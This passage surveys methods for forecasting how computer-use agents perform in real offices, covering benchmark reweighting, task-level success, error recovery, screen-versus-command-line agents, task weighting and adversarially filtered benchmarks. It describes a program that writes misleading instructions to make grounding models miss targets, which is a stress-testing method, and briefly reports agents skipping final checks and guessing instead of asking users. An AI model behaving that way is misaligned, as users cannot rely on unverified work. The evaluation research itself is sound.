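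In a harder experiment, Mandoline used eight language models' results on one set of sentence pairs to estimate their scores on a more varied set. The models had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Mandoline's estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the best alternative and 6.2 without correction. It ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of models correctly, and the only mistakes were among the top three models, which were within a point of each other.

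The estimate's error depends heavily on the choice of rules. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues started with one obvious rule and got an average error of 16.9 points. Adding three more rules reduced the error to 5.9 points. A fifth, taken from a classifier trained to distinguish the old data from the new, reduced it to 0.6. In a real deployment nobody would know the true accuracy, so nobody could tell from the estimate alone that four rules were too few.

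Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that shows why adding rules doesn't always help. One part of the bound depends on the relevant changes that the rules leave out, and another grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the number of items. Adding a rule can reduce the first part but increase the second, and the same trade-off applies to adding bins.

#### Entropic projection

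Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, take a different approach. They choose some averages that the reweighted data must match and, among all the weights that match them, pick the set closest to equal weights. ("Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.) There is only one such set, and each item's weight is proportional to

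exp(ξ1 × φ1 + ξ2 × φ2 + …)

where the φ's are the item's properties and the computer finds the ξ's that make the averages match. If the only properties are the size bins, the result is again deployment share over benchmark share.

This method's advantage appears when matching several properties at once, because it can match the shares of target sizes, crowding levels and target types separately, without needing the share of every combination. But it assumes that the properties go together in deployment much as they do in the benchmark. If tiny targets are nearly always crowded in the benchmark but usually stand alone at work, matching the separate shares won't correct that difference.

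Amoukou and colleagues cut each property into ten bins and match the share in each bin, because matching only the overall average can mislead. If half the targets at work are 10 pixels wide and half are 50, the average is 30, but a test made entirely of 30-pixel targets would be a poor substitute. Some averages are impossible to match, and their program then uses the nearest one it can reach. For example, if the average target at work is 60 pixels wide and the widest in the benchmark is 50, no weights can produce an average of 60.

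They tested the method on tables of data about people, such as census and health records. In 292 experiments where they changed the mix by one feature, its estimates of the new error rate were off by 0.7 to 1.4 points on average, depending on how much the shift helped or hurt the model. Estimates using weights from a classifier that tells old data from new were off by 1.5 to 2.8 points. They didn't compare the method with Mandoline.

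#### Methods that use the model's confidence

Newer methods often drop the weights. One family uses the model's confidence in each answer instead. The analyst finds the confidence level below which the share of old items equals the model's known error rate, then estimates the error rate on the new items as the share that fall below the same level. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the predictions of an outside model and gives each model more influence when it is more confident.

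They compared eleven versions of these methods on 18 changes in image data. The average error was 13.8 points for importance weighting, for which they cite Mandoline, 8.5 for a simple confidence threshold, 6.7 for a method that also matches the overall distribution of predictions, and 6.5 for their own method. When they replaced the outside model with random predictions, their method's error rose only to 8.1, so most of its advantage over importance weighting doesn't come from the outside model.

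Reweighting appears to lose heavily here, partly because the test suited it badly. Many of the 18 changes added noise or blur to the images, which lowers accuracy on every kind of image, so reweighting can't correct for it. Importance weighting also beat the new method on handwritten digits, by 6.9 points to 12.4. The face experiment is a closer comparison for a change in the mix of known target sizes.

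Confidence methods are also awkward for computer-use agents. Many agents return coordinates without a probability, and an agent that gives coordinates on the wrong scale could assign high confidence to every miss. One could instead send a sample of deployment screenshots to a second model and count how often both models click the same element. This wouldn't measure accuracy directly, because two models can agree on the wrong button. But if they agree much less often on the deployment screenshots than on benchmark targets of the same size, the accuracies in the table probably don't apply to that office.

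## Going from single clicks to whole tasks

In the worked example, the forecast for Model A was that it would land 90.15% of its clicks. But the office wants finished tasks. Suppose that a task takes ten clicks, that every one of them has to land, and that each is independent of the others. A's chance of finishing is then

0.9015^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. Model B, at 86.8% per click, would finish about 24%, so A's lead of 3.35 points per click becomes a lead of 11 points per task. To finish 90% of its ten-click tasks on these assumptions, an agent would have to land 98.95% of its clicks. For hundred-click tasks it would need about 99.9%.

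Real tasks differ from this calculation in two ways. Difficult clicks tend to occur together, and agents can correct some of their mistakes. Both usually make the true figure higher than 35%, but the click score isn't enough to calculate how much higher.

### Hard clicks come in bunches

Suppose A lands 99% of its clicks in half of the tasks and 81.3% in the other half, perhaps because the second half involve a crowded old accounting program. Its average is still 90.15% per click. A would finish 90% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, or about 52% overall. If every task instead contained five clicks of each kind, A would finish only 34%, even though the click shares and the reweighted score would be the same.

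A company therefore needs to record which task each click belonged to. If all the tiny targets are in a drawing program that staff open once a week, missing them makes only a few tasks fail. But if every invoice requires one click on a tiny target, then A, which hits 60% of those, can't finish more than 60% of invoices without correcting its mistakes.

Long tasks also complicate matters because they account for most of the clicks. If staff do 90 tasks of five clicks each and ten tasks of 100 clicks each, the long tasks account for 69% of the clicks but only 10% of the tasks. A click table for this office would mostly describe that 10%. It is better to estimate the chance of success for each logged task and then average over the tasks.

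*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, shows how strongly successes can cluster. It has 108 long tasks, and its graders check an average of 27 points in each. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it had passed each check independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in 10 million. The comparison is rough because the checks don't all carry the same credit, but the agent's successes are clearly far from independent.

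### Noticing and repairing mistakes

If an agent lands a share a of its clicks and repairs a share r of its misses, each click ends well with probability

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − r)

With click accuracy a at 90.15%, repairing half of the misses raises success on ten independent clicks from 35% to 60%, and repairing 80% raises it to 82%. Repairing half of the misses helps exactly as much as halving the number of misses, so the repair rate r deserves as much attention as a. But r is harder to measure, because a test with fixed screenshots gives the agent no chance to repair a miss, and some misses, such as accidentally clicking "Send", can't be repaired at all.

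Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, measured how well agents recover from mistakes on physical Android phones. They first mapped ten apps, recording 2,909 distinct screens and the actions that connect them. Eleven models then attempted each of 169 tasks twice, once with a short instruction and once with step-by-step directions, with a limit of 15 actions per attempt. An AI evaluator compared video of each step with the map and labelled the step as on a valid route, making no progress, straying from the route or returning to it. People checked a 10% sample of the labels.

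Of the 3,718 runs, 1,294 succeeded, and 51.24% of those successes included at least one wrong turn or loop. A forecast of the success rate that assumed every wrong turn makes a run fail would have been far too low.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9% with either kind of instruction, but the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on a valid route. Sol recovered from 56% to 58% of its wrong turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered from about 80% but finished only about a third of the tasks. A buyer therefore can't infer an agent's recovery rate from its success rate. These results don't prove that Sol would handle the same mistake worse, because Sol strays less often and the mistakes it still makes may be the hardest to undo.

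Zhang and colleagues also compared runs that had strayed at about the same point in the same task. Agents that got back on course within three steps completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those that didn't. The mistakes may have differed, so the quick recovery may not have caused the difference. Even among the 1,301 runs in which the agent recovered from every wrong turn, only 31% succeeded, presumably because many ran out of actions or went wrong in some other way.

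An agent can repair a mistake only if it understands what its last action did. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests this by having models put three shuffled screenshots from a recording of office work in the right order. The best result was 65.1%. In another test, models saw the screen before and after a single action and had to identify the action. F1-scores reached 0.96 for clicks but only 0.76 for drags. A model that can't tell that a drag took place will probably also struggle to see that one went wrong.

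The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. They left most of their tasks unfinished, so this low share doesn't show that they made few mistakes.

### Does better grounding finish more tasks?

The best-known evidence that better grounding improves performance on whole tasks comes from Xie and colleagues. They trained a grounding model called JEDI on four million examples and paired it with a general model that acted as planner. At each step, the planner received the screen and the history of earlier actions and wrote a short instruction, which JEDI turned into a concrete action with coordinates. They added no other components, so that any gain would be easier to attribute to the grounding.

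They ran these pairs on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. OpenAI's o3 completed 23% of the tasks alone and 51% when paired with JEDI-7B, the larger version. This was in 2025, when general models were much worse at placing clicks than they are now.

The gain for GPT-4o was also large, from 5% to 27%, but it is less convincing. Xie and colleagues' project website lists a limit of 15 steps for the 5% run and 100 for the 27% run, so some of the improvement may come from the extra steps. JEDI's training data also included screenshots from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, so the effect could be smaller in software that the grounding model has never seen.

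Comparing JEDI-3B with JEDI-7B avoids the difference in steps. With GPT-4o as the planner, they scored 24.0% and 27.0% on OSWorld. On OSWorld-G, the grounding test made from the same kind of screenshots, they scored 50.9% and 54.1%. The model with better grounding again finished more tasks, though the 3-point gap isn't large next to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.05 and 1.81 points).

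#### What else changes the task score

The planner mattered about as much as the grounding did. With JEDI-7B doing the grounding, replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner raised the OSWorld score by 24 points, from 27% to 51%. Adding JEDI to o3 gave a similar gain of 28 points.

An agent with a higher grounding score can also do worse on whole tasks. In Xie and colleagues' results, UI-TARS-72B hit 57.1% of the OSWorld-G targets and OpenAI's Operator hit 40.6%, but Operator completed 32.6% of whole OSWorld tasks and UI-TARS-72B completed 22.7%.

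The software around a model, or harness, also makes a large difference. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers and when it checks its work. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports 61.1% for o3 in a harness called Agent S3, 10 points above o3 with JEDI at the same limit of 100 steps. With GPT-5, Agent S3 reached 62.6%, and 69.9% when a judging program picked the best of several attempts. Picking the best attempt works well on a test machine that can be reset, but an office can't submit the same tax return several times and keep the best one.

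The latest results depend on the harness too. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Opus 5 and scores 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark. Anthropic's own agent scores 83.4% with the same model. A buyer who looks up "Claude Opus 5" on a leaderboard could find either score, and neither will apply if the buyer's harness is unlike both of the ones tested.

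#### From two minutes to an hour and a half

Agents have overtaken people on the original kind of OSWorld task. The benchmark's first human testers completed 72.4% of the tasks. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 86.0% in August without running code or reading a list of screen elements. But the median task takes a person only about two minutes.

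The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One requires the agent to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding receipts in email and bank records, recovering an employee number from an old report, and reacting to a message that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, scoring 20.6%, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. These tests used the June 2026 release and didn't include Fable 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

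*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents handled basic control of the screen well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped their final checks, so misplaced clicks don't seem to explain their failures. Alibaba's model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) scores 81.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can zoom in and 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but 13.9% on OSWorld 2.0. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score is of little use for forecasting performance on ninety-minute jobs.

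Grounding accuracy therefore seems to matter a lot when it is low and hardly at all once it is high. A company can roughly forecast success on a logged task by multiplying together each click's chance of success, counting repaired misses, and the chance that the agent plans the task correctly. In the ten-click example with half of the misses repaired, a planning success rate of 80% would reduce the forecast from 60% to 48%. A company has to run whole tasks to measure the planning rate, so if it can run a fair number of its own, it should use their success rate directly and keep the click table for diagnosing failures.

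### Agents don't click like people

Logs of human clicks are also an imperfect guide to how agents work, because a person may click 150 times to rename 50 files, while an agent may do it with one typed command.

In the office recordings that Pillai and colleagues sampled, 70.8% of the actions were clicks, 11.1% were drags, and 7.2% were key commands. These shares only approximate the original mix because they exclude actions that failed a human review for clarity. Among the agents in *OSWORLD 2.0*, 27.4% of actions were clicks, 24.7% were terminal commands, 14.0% were keyboard shortcuts, and 13.9% were waiting. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to other programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on these methods and 37% on working through the screen.

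The clicks that an agent still makes are unlikely to be a random sample of the clicks that people make. Suppose staff make 1,000 clicks, 50 of them on targets under 16 pixels. An agent replaces three-quarters of the other 950 with commands but still has to make the 50 small ones. Small targets then make up 17% of its clicks instead of 5%. With Model A's accuracy, the click score would fall from 90.2% to about 86%, but the agent would do the work better, with about 40 misses instead of 98, because it clicks so much less.

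An agent's clicks could also be easier than expected. For example, an agent that moves the text cursor with the keyboard avoids some of the hardest targets. The only reliable way to find out is to log a trial of the agent itself. Each model needs new logs, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 would click quite differently in the same office.

Agents also look at the screen less often than people do. Many can now issue several actions at once and look only after the last one. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps when it could do this, or nearly five actions per look. If the first action misses its target, the rest may land in the wrong window. The model still completed slightly more tasks this way than when it took one action at a time (20.6% against 18.5%), so it apparently chose fairly well when to look.

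#### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command line

Benchmarks for screen agents and command-line agents normally use different tasks, which makes the two kinds of agent hard to compare. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave both kinds the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same starting files and final checks. The screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents had to use a prepared set of commands for each program, known as skills, and were not allowed to edit the output files directly.

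The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds per task. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2% but took only 188 seconds. The gap in completion rate was larger when the same model used both interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% by screen, and both it and GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% by command line.

Missing skills caused most of the command-line agents' trouble. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the points the graders checked. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the skills using the graders' information about what was missing, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this figure as a diagnostic upper limit, because no company has a grader that can identify in advance the commands its agent will need.

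The mix of work can reverse the order of the two leading agents:

| Kind of work | GPT-5.4 by screen | GPT-5.5 by command line |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% |

An office that splits its time evenly between the web and presentations should expect about 83% from the screen agent and 41% from the command-line agent. An office that splits its time evenly between documents and CAD should expect about 49% from the screen agent and 66% from the command-line agent. The samples are small (the web percentages imply only 17 tasks), but these gaps are much too large to ignore.

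Zhou and colleagues also read 80 failed runs of each kind. They attributed 61.3% of the screen agent's failures to carrying out steps wrongly, for example in the wrong order or without a required confirmation, and 38.7% to not finding the right menu or control. Even if the second group were all grounding errors, perfect grounding would leave most of the failures.

These results are for agents restricted to one method. Most companies would allow both, and an agent with that choice could score higher than either column in the table if it chooses well, but it could also do worse. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the model that switched between methods most often, MiniMax M3, also had the largest share of runs that earned no credit, although it was a weaker model to begin with.

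### Which tasks people need done

Moving from clicks to tasks doesn't get rid of the problem of weights, since the score on a task benchmark is an average too.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs and the activities they involve. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 benchmark tasks to kinds of work. In a check of 90 examples, the model agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. The researchers then added employment and median pay for each occupation from official statistics.

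Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers, and most of those tasks are programming. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks are digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. They suggest that developers favor work that is easy to specify and grade, which seems right, since tests can grade a program but two good managers may disagree about whether a plan is good.

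These employment shares shouldn't be used directly as weights for a computer-use agent, because they count workers rather than time at a screen. A nurse counts as one worker whether the nurse spends one hour a day at a screen or six. The digital share corrects for some of this, but it is based on how many of an occupation's listed tasks are digital, not on how long those tasks take. The figures are most useful for finding large gaps. If a benchmark has almost no legal work, a law firm shouldn't expect the benchmark's average to apply to it, whatever the exact weights are.

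*OSWORLD 2.0* similarly matches each of its tasks to a family of occupations and uses total wages as a stand-in for economic value. Document preparation has the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. These shares help describe what the benchmark covers, but the headline score still counts each of the 108 tasks once. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, working from online discussions, tutorials and their own experience. A task's link to a well-paid occupation doesn't show that anyone in that occupation does it often.

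Phones have the same problem on a smaller scale. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* introduces MobileWorld-Real, a test with more than 400 tasks in over 100 apps on real phones. The report's own model completes 92.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol completes 85.4%. Sol completed only 63.9% of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, which also ran in everyday apps on real phones. Their limit of 15 actions may explain some of the difference. Their choice of tasks may too, since they picked long ones and avoided goals near an app's opening screen. Both tests are closer to ordinary phone use than a simulator is, yet Sol's scores on them differ by more than 20 points. Choosing between the two scores would require knowing how often people ask for each kind of task.

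### Exposure to the gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that benchmarks can be systematically too optimistic, by a factor of two in its main case. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer, and longer planks between them sag more. On a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. Someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

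The general rule is to weight each gap by its length, since longer gaps contain more of the tasks that users bring:

experienced gap = (average of the squared gaps) ÷ (average gap)

For the bridge this is 34 ÷ 5, or 6.8 again. If the pylons stand at random places with a constant average density (a Poisson process), the experienced gap is exactly twice the average gap. The expected squared error in the model is proportional to the length of the gap, so it doubles too. A benchmark that counted every gap once would measure half the error that users meet.

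The doubling depends on those assumptions. With evenly spaced pylons there is no difference, and in the bridge example the factor is 1.36. The doubling also requires a benchmark that samples gaps instead of tasks, and users whose tasks fall evenly across the whole range. Office work isn't spread evenly. A clerk who enters the same kind of invoice 200 times a day stays on one short stretch of the bridge, which may well be solid because common software appears often in training data. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how well an agent performs for that clerk.

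The argument is a good reason to ask how often users will encounter tasks an agent is bad at. It doesn't justify doubling any benchmark's failure rate, especially since the error in the model is the squared distance from a correct number, not the share of tasks that fail.

### Four ways to weight a task

Even with perfect records, a company has to decide what a task should count for. In this invented office, one agent does three kinds of work:

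| Task | Times a week | Minutes each | Hourly wage | Staff who would hand it over first | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a customer record | 180 | 2 | $25 | 30% | 95% |
| Process an expense claim | 18 | 20 | $30 | 65% | 60% |
| Prepare a bid | 2 | 180 | $80 | 5% | 20% |

Four ways of weighting the tasks give different but correct overall scores for the same agent. Weighting tasks by frequency gives 91%. Each kind of task takes up six hours a week in total, so weighting by time gives the plain average of the three success rates, 58%. Weighting by wages gives 43%, and weighting by which tasks staff would hand over first gives 69%.

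Weighting tasks by **frequency** estimates how often a request will succeed. It ignores task size, so a failed bid counts no more than a failed record update. The score also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If a clerk updates 20 records in one sitting, the log might show one task or 20.

Weighting tasks by time spent is the better starting point for estimating how much work an agent could take over. But a task may take people a long time only because the software is slow. The weighting also leaves out the time someone needs to check the agent's work. If an expense claim takes a person 20 minutes and checking the agent's version takes 15, even a perfect agent saves only five minutes.

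**Economic value**, measured by wages, shows which work costs the employer most, but it is a poor measure of what a mistake costs. A payroll clerk who enters a wrong bank account number can lose the company far more than the clerk earns in an hour. Wages also leave out unpaid work, which matters for an assistant that people use at home.

Asking staff which tasks they want to delegate may be the best way to predict which tasks an agent will actually receive, if staff are free to choose. The answers leave out tasks that nobody thought to mention, and they can change within a week once staff start using the agent. Staff who worry about their jobs also have a reason to leave some tasks out, and a manager might list completely different tasks.

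Frequency is usually the right choice for forecasting the success rate that users will see, with results for long and short tasks shown separately. Time or value makes more sense for deciding whether the agent is worth buying, after subtracting the cost of checking and of failures. A company that hasn't settled on a purpose should look at all four. A single average would be useless if they disagree as much as they do in this example.

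#### The tasks missing from usage logs

AI companies can use logs of what people ask their agents to do to weight benchmark tasks by frequency. These logs may underrepresent tasks the agent does badly, because users who have learned its weaknesses may have stopped asking for them.

Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks it wants to delegate, 700 easy and 300 hard. The agent completes 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so it would complete 78.5% of all 1,000. After a few bad experiences, staff do 270 of the hard tasks themselves. The log now contains 730 tasks, and the agent's success rate on them is 92.7%.

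A new model then completes 80% of the hard tasks. This adds only 1.6 points to the score weighted by the log, bringing it to 94.4%, but adds 12 points to the score weighted by everything the office wanted done, bringing it to 90.5%. A company that relied on the log would probably conclude that the new model isn't worth the extra money.

Something similar happens on the bridge in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Users who can see the pylons cross the 2-metre spans and avoid the 8-metre ones. Their experience of the bridge is much better than its average because they avoid most of its length.

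Records of the work people did before they had an agent avoid this problem, though they leave out tasks that nobody attempted until an agent made them practical. Logging the requests that users cancel or take back also helps, as does asking staff every few months what they have stopped sending to the agent.

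## When deliberately hard items mislead about capability

The builders of deliberately hard benchmarks may leave out much of what an agent does well, while usage logs can leave out the tasks it does badly.

The simplest way to make a benchmark harder is to choose a harder subject. ScreenSpot-Pro did this, and did not use any model's answers to decide which items to keep.

Another way is to run one or more models on a large pool of items and discard those they get right, which researchers call adversarial filtering. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its builders removed the questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly.

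Builders can also write new items until a model fails. Sometimes crowdworkers write the items and see the model's answer after each attempt, and sometimes a program writes them.

### The selection effect

Suppose models M and N each get 90% of an office's clicks right. A benchmark builder collects 1,000 of these clicks, runs M on them and keeps only the 100 that M misses. M therefore scores 0% on the benchmark. N scores 90% if the two models' errors are independent, but only 50% if it shares half of M's misses.

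Anyone who sees only this benchmark will conclude that N is far better than M, although the two are equally accurate in the office. If the builder had filtered with N instead, N would have scored 0. A third model that gets 80% of the office's clicks right, with errors independent of M's, would score 80% on the benchmark filtered with M. If N shared half of M's failures, it would score lower than the third model, which makes twice as many mistakes in the office.

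The overlap between real models' failures varies a lot by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it examined failed on the same 5% or so of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen. But on 130 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the 52 models with complete results never all failed on the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are related or both are accurate. Independence is therefore a poor default assumption, but finding N's score on M's failures requires running N on them.

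### A program that writes instructions until a click misses

*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that searches for instructions a grounding model fails. Given a Windows screenshot and a target, GPT-4.1 writes several instructions describing the target, and the grounding model tries each one. GPT-4.1 then explains what made the successful instructions easy and plans harder ones. Its prompt suggests using confusing spatial phrases, icons that look alike, elements with similar functions and misleading text nearby. The loop stops after ten rounds or once it has five instructions that make the model miss. GPT-4.1 then rejects instructions with wrong details and picks the remaining one that loosely matches the fewest elements on the screen.

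Jandial and colleagues report a success rate of up to 84%. This is the share of failure-causing instructions that human annotators judged to be correct, and it doesn't measure how often the program made a model fail. They tested the program on 50 images and two small models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. The rate for UGround was 82.1%, and the published percentages are consistent with 32 correct instructions out of 39. If so, the program found a valid failure on 32 of the 50 images (64%), and the other seven instructions were wrong. Without the final selection step, only 62.0% of the failure-causing instructions were correct.

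These checks make the instructions less ambiguous, although the instruction with the fewest loose matches may still have some. Nobody checked whether the instructions sounded natural. One description in the paper's wider collection is "Select the icon between Table and Online Pictures", for a button most people would call "Pictures".

It matters a great deal whether real instructions describe targets by position and appearance. When Jandial and colleagues altered clear instructions with spelling mistakes, synonyms or paraphrases, UGround-V1-7B missed 1.3% of its targets. With a wide range of descriptions based on position and appearance, it missed 22.6%. A company whose agent has a separate planner could save the planner's instructions along with the clicks and count how many describe a target by nearby elements.

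Jandial and colleagues also tested eleven other models on the instructions that UGround-V1-7B had failed, which provides some real values for N. OpenAI's Operator missed 12.5% of them, compared with 13.5% on the wider collection of descriptions, about what we would expect if its errors were independent of UGround-V1-7B's. The smaller UGround-V1-2B missed 62.5%, compared with 39.5% on the wider collection, so it evidently shares many of the 7B model's weaknesses. The set of failed instructions has only about 32 items, so each one changes a model's miss rate on that set by about 3 percentage points.

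### Chance failures and wrong answer keys

M's score of 0 will rise when someone reruns M, even if M hasn't changed. Suppose that M always misses 50 of the 1,000 clicks and has about a 5% chance of missing each of the other 950. It will miss about 100 in one run, as before. If the builder keeps those 100 and reruns M on them, M will hit about 47. A developer who updated the model between the two runs could easily credit the update with a 47-point improvement.

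The builder can remove most of these chance failures by running M several times and keeping only the items it always misses. But the kept items are then more likely to have wrong answer keys, because a good model is marked wrong on such items every time. If annotators drew the rectangle around the wrong button in 20 of the 1,000 items, and M always clicks the right button, these errors make up 2% of the pool but 20% of M's 100 misses. They would make up two-thirds of a better model's 30 misses.

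OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how many of a benchmark's hard problems can be flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that experts had already checked. OpenAI took the 138 that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, usually tests that would reject a correct solution. Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was invalid. That looks too low, since the roughly 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit alone make up 16% of the set. But the flaw rate is probably much lower among the problems that o3 solved consistently.

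OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that its organizers screened against leading models, has a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that improves could lose points by giving the correct one.

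### Whether filtering is fair to the models that do it

The debate over filtering began with language tests. By 2021, models scored as well as people on most of the popular ones, and several groups had started collecting questions that fooled a particular model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the old tests were poor but argued that finding examples that current models fail on is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

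Bowman and Dahl's main concern was validity, meaning that a better score should be strong evidence of being better at the task. Filtering removes items that test skills the filtering model has already mastered, even if the task still requires those skills. If the filtering model never misses a large button, the filtered set will contain no large buttons, and a new model that often misses them will lose no points for it. Filtering also rewards models for differing from the filtering model. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could climb the leaderboard by avoiding the data that the filtering model was trained on, so that the new model makes different mistakes but no fewer of them.

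Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Bowman, tested how serious this is in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models as filters on four data sets. For each filter, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples, removed the examples that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

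Filtering made the tests harder. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would get about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. When a model's own pretrained version did the filtering, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

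The stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They found similar signs of unfairness in data sets where people write questions to fool a model, but this evidence is weaker because only two of their 18 models had been used as the model to fool.

They suggested that the rankings might have changed either because filtering produced unreliable tests or because it pushed every model's score so close to chance that the order was mostly luck. Their experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but Li's later work partly does.

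#### Panels of models

Li studied benchmarks that use a panel of several models as the filter. Suppose M is one of four models on a panel, and the builders keep an item only if fewer than two of the models solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves an item, the builders keep it if M fails and drop it if M succeeds. M's answers during filtering can therefore lower its score but never raise it, as long as the builders score those same answers.

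This penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points with eight members and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64. When Li scored the BigCodeBench models on a second prompt format not used in the voting, the penalty with eight members was only 1.24 points. Most of the original penalty was therefore specific to the answers used in the voting and did not reflect a weakness that carried over to the other format.

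Models from the same family as a panel member also score lower, though the drop is smaller than for the panel members themselves. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models scored an average of 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

Li also compared how 75 models ranked on the original MMLU questions and on the subset that MMLU-Pro kept. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 in random subsets of the same size. Nearly all of the excess came from models that scored close to guessing. Among the models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range for random subsets. After adding 79 models derived from the panel's members, Li found 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the model that lost its lead was descended from Llama-2, the family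 that had held four of the panel's eight votes.

Both of Phang and colleagues' explanations therefore seem partly right. Luck in scores near the guessing level explains most of the reordering, and the panel may explain the results for Llama-2's descendants. The second conclusion is less certain because people also reviewed and removed questions after the filter ran, and Li couldn't separate the effects of the two steps.

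### The case for hard items

When items are easy, it takes many more of them to rank good models. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy takes a few thousand examples, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, although both remove 5% of the errors.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends tasks that about half of agents pass. In Rasch's model, an item gives P × (1 − P) information about an agent's ability, where P is the agent's chance of success. An item with a 50% chance gives about as much information as 13 items with a 98% chance. By the same formula, items that hardly any agent passes are nearly useless for ranking, so builders who keep making items harder can end up with a benchmark that ranks agents poorly.

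Making a test harder can leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by removing those that nearly all models got right or could answer without looking closely at the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the top three stayed the same and the rank correlation with the full pool was 0.98. The gap between the best five and the worst five widened from 26.9 to 32.3 points. The smaller set seems clearly better for choosing between those models.

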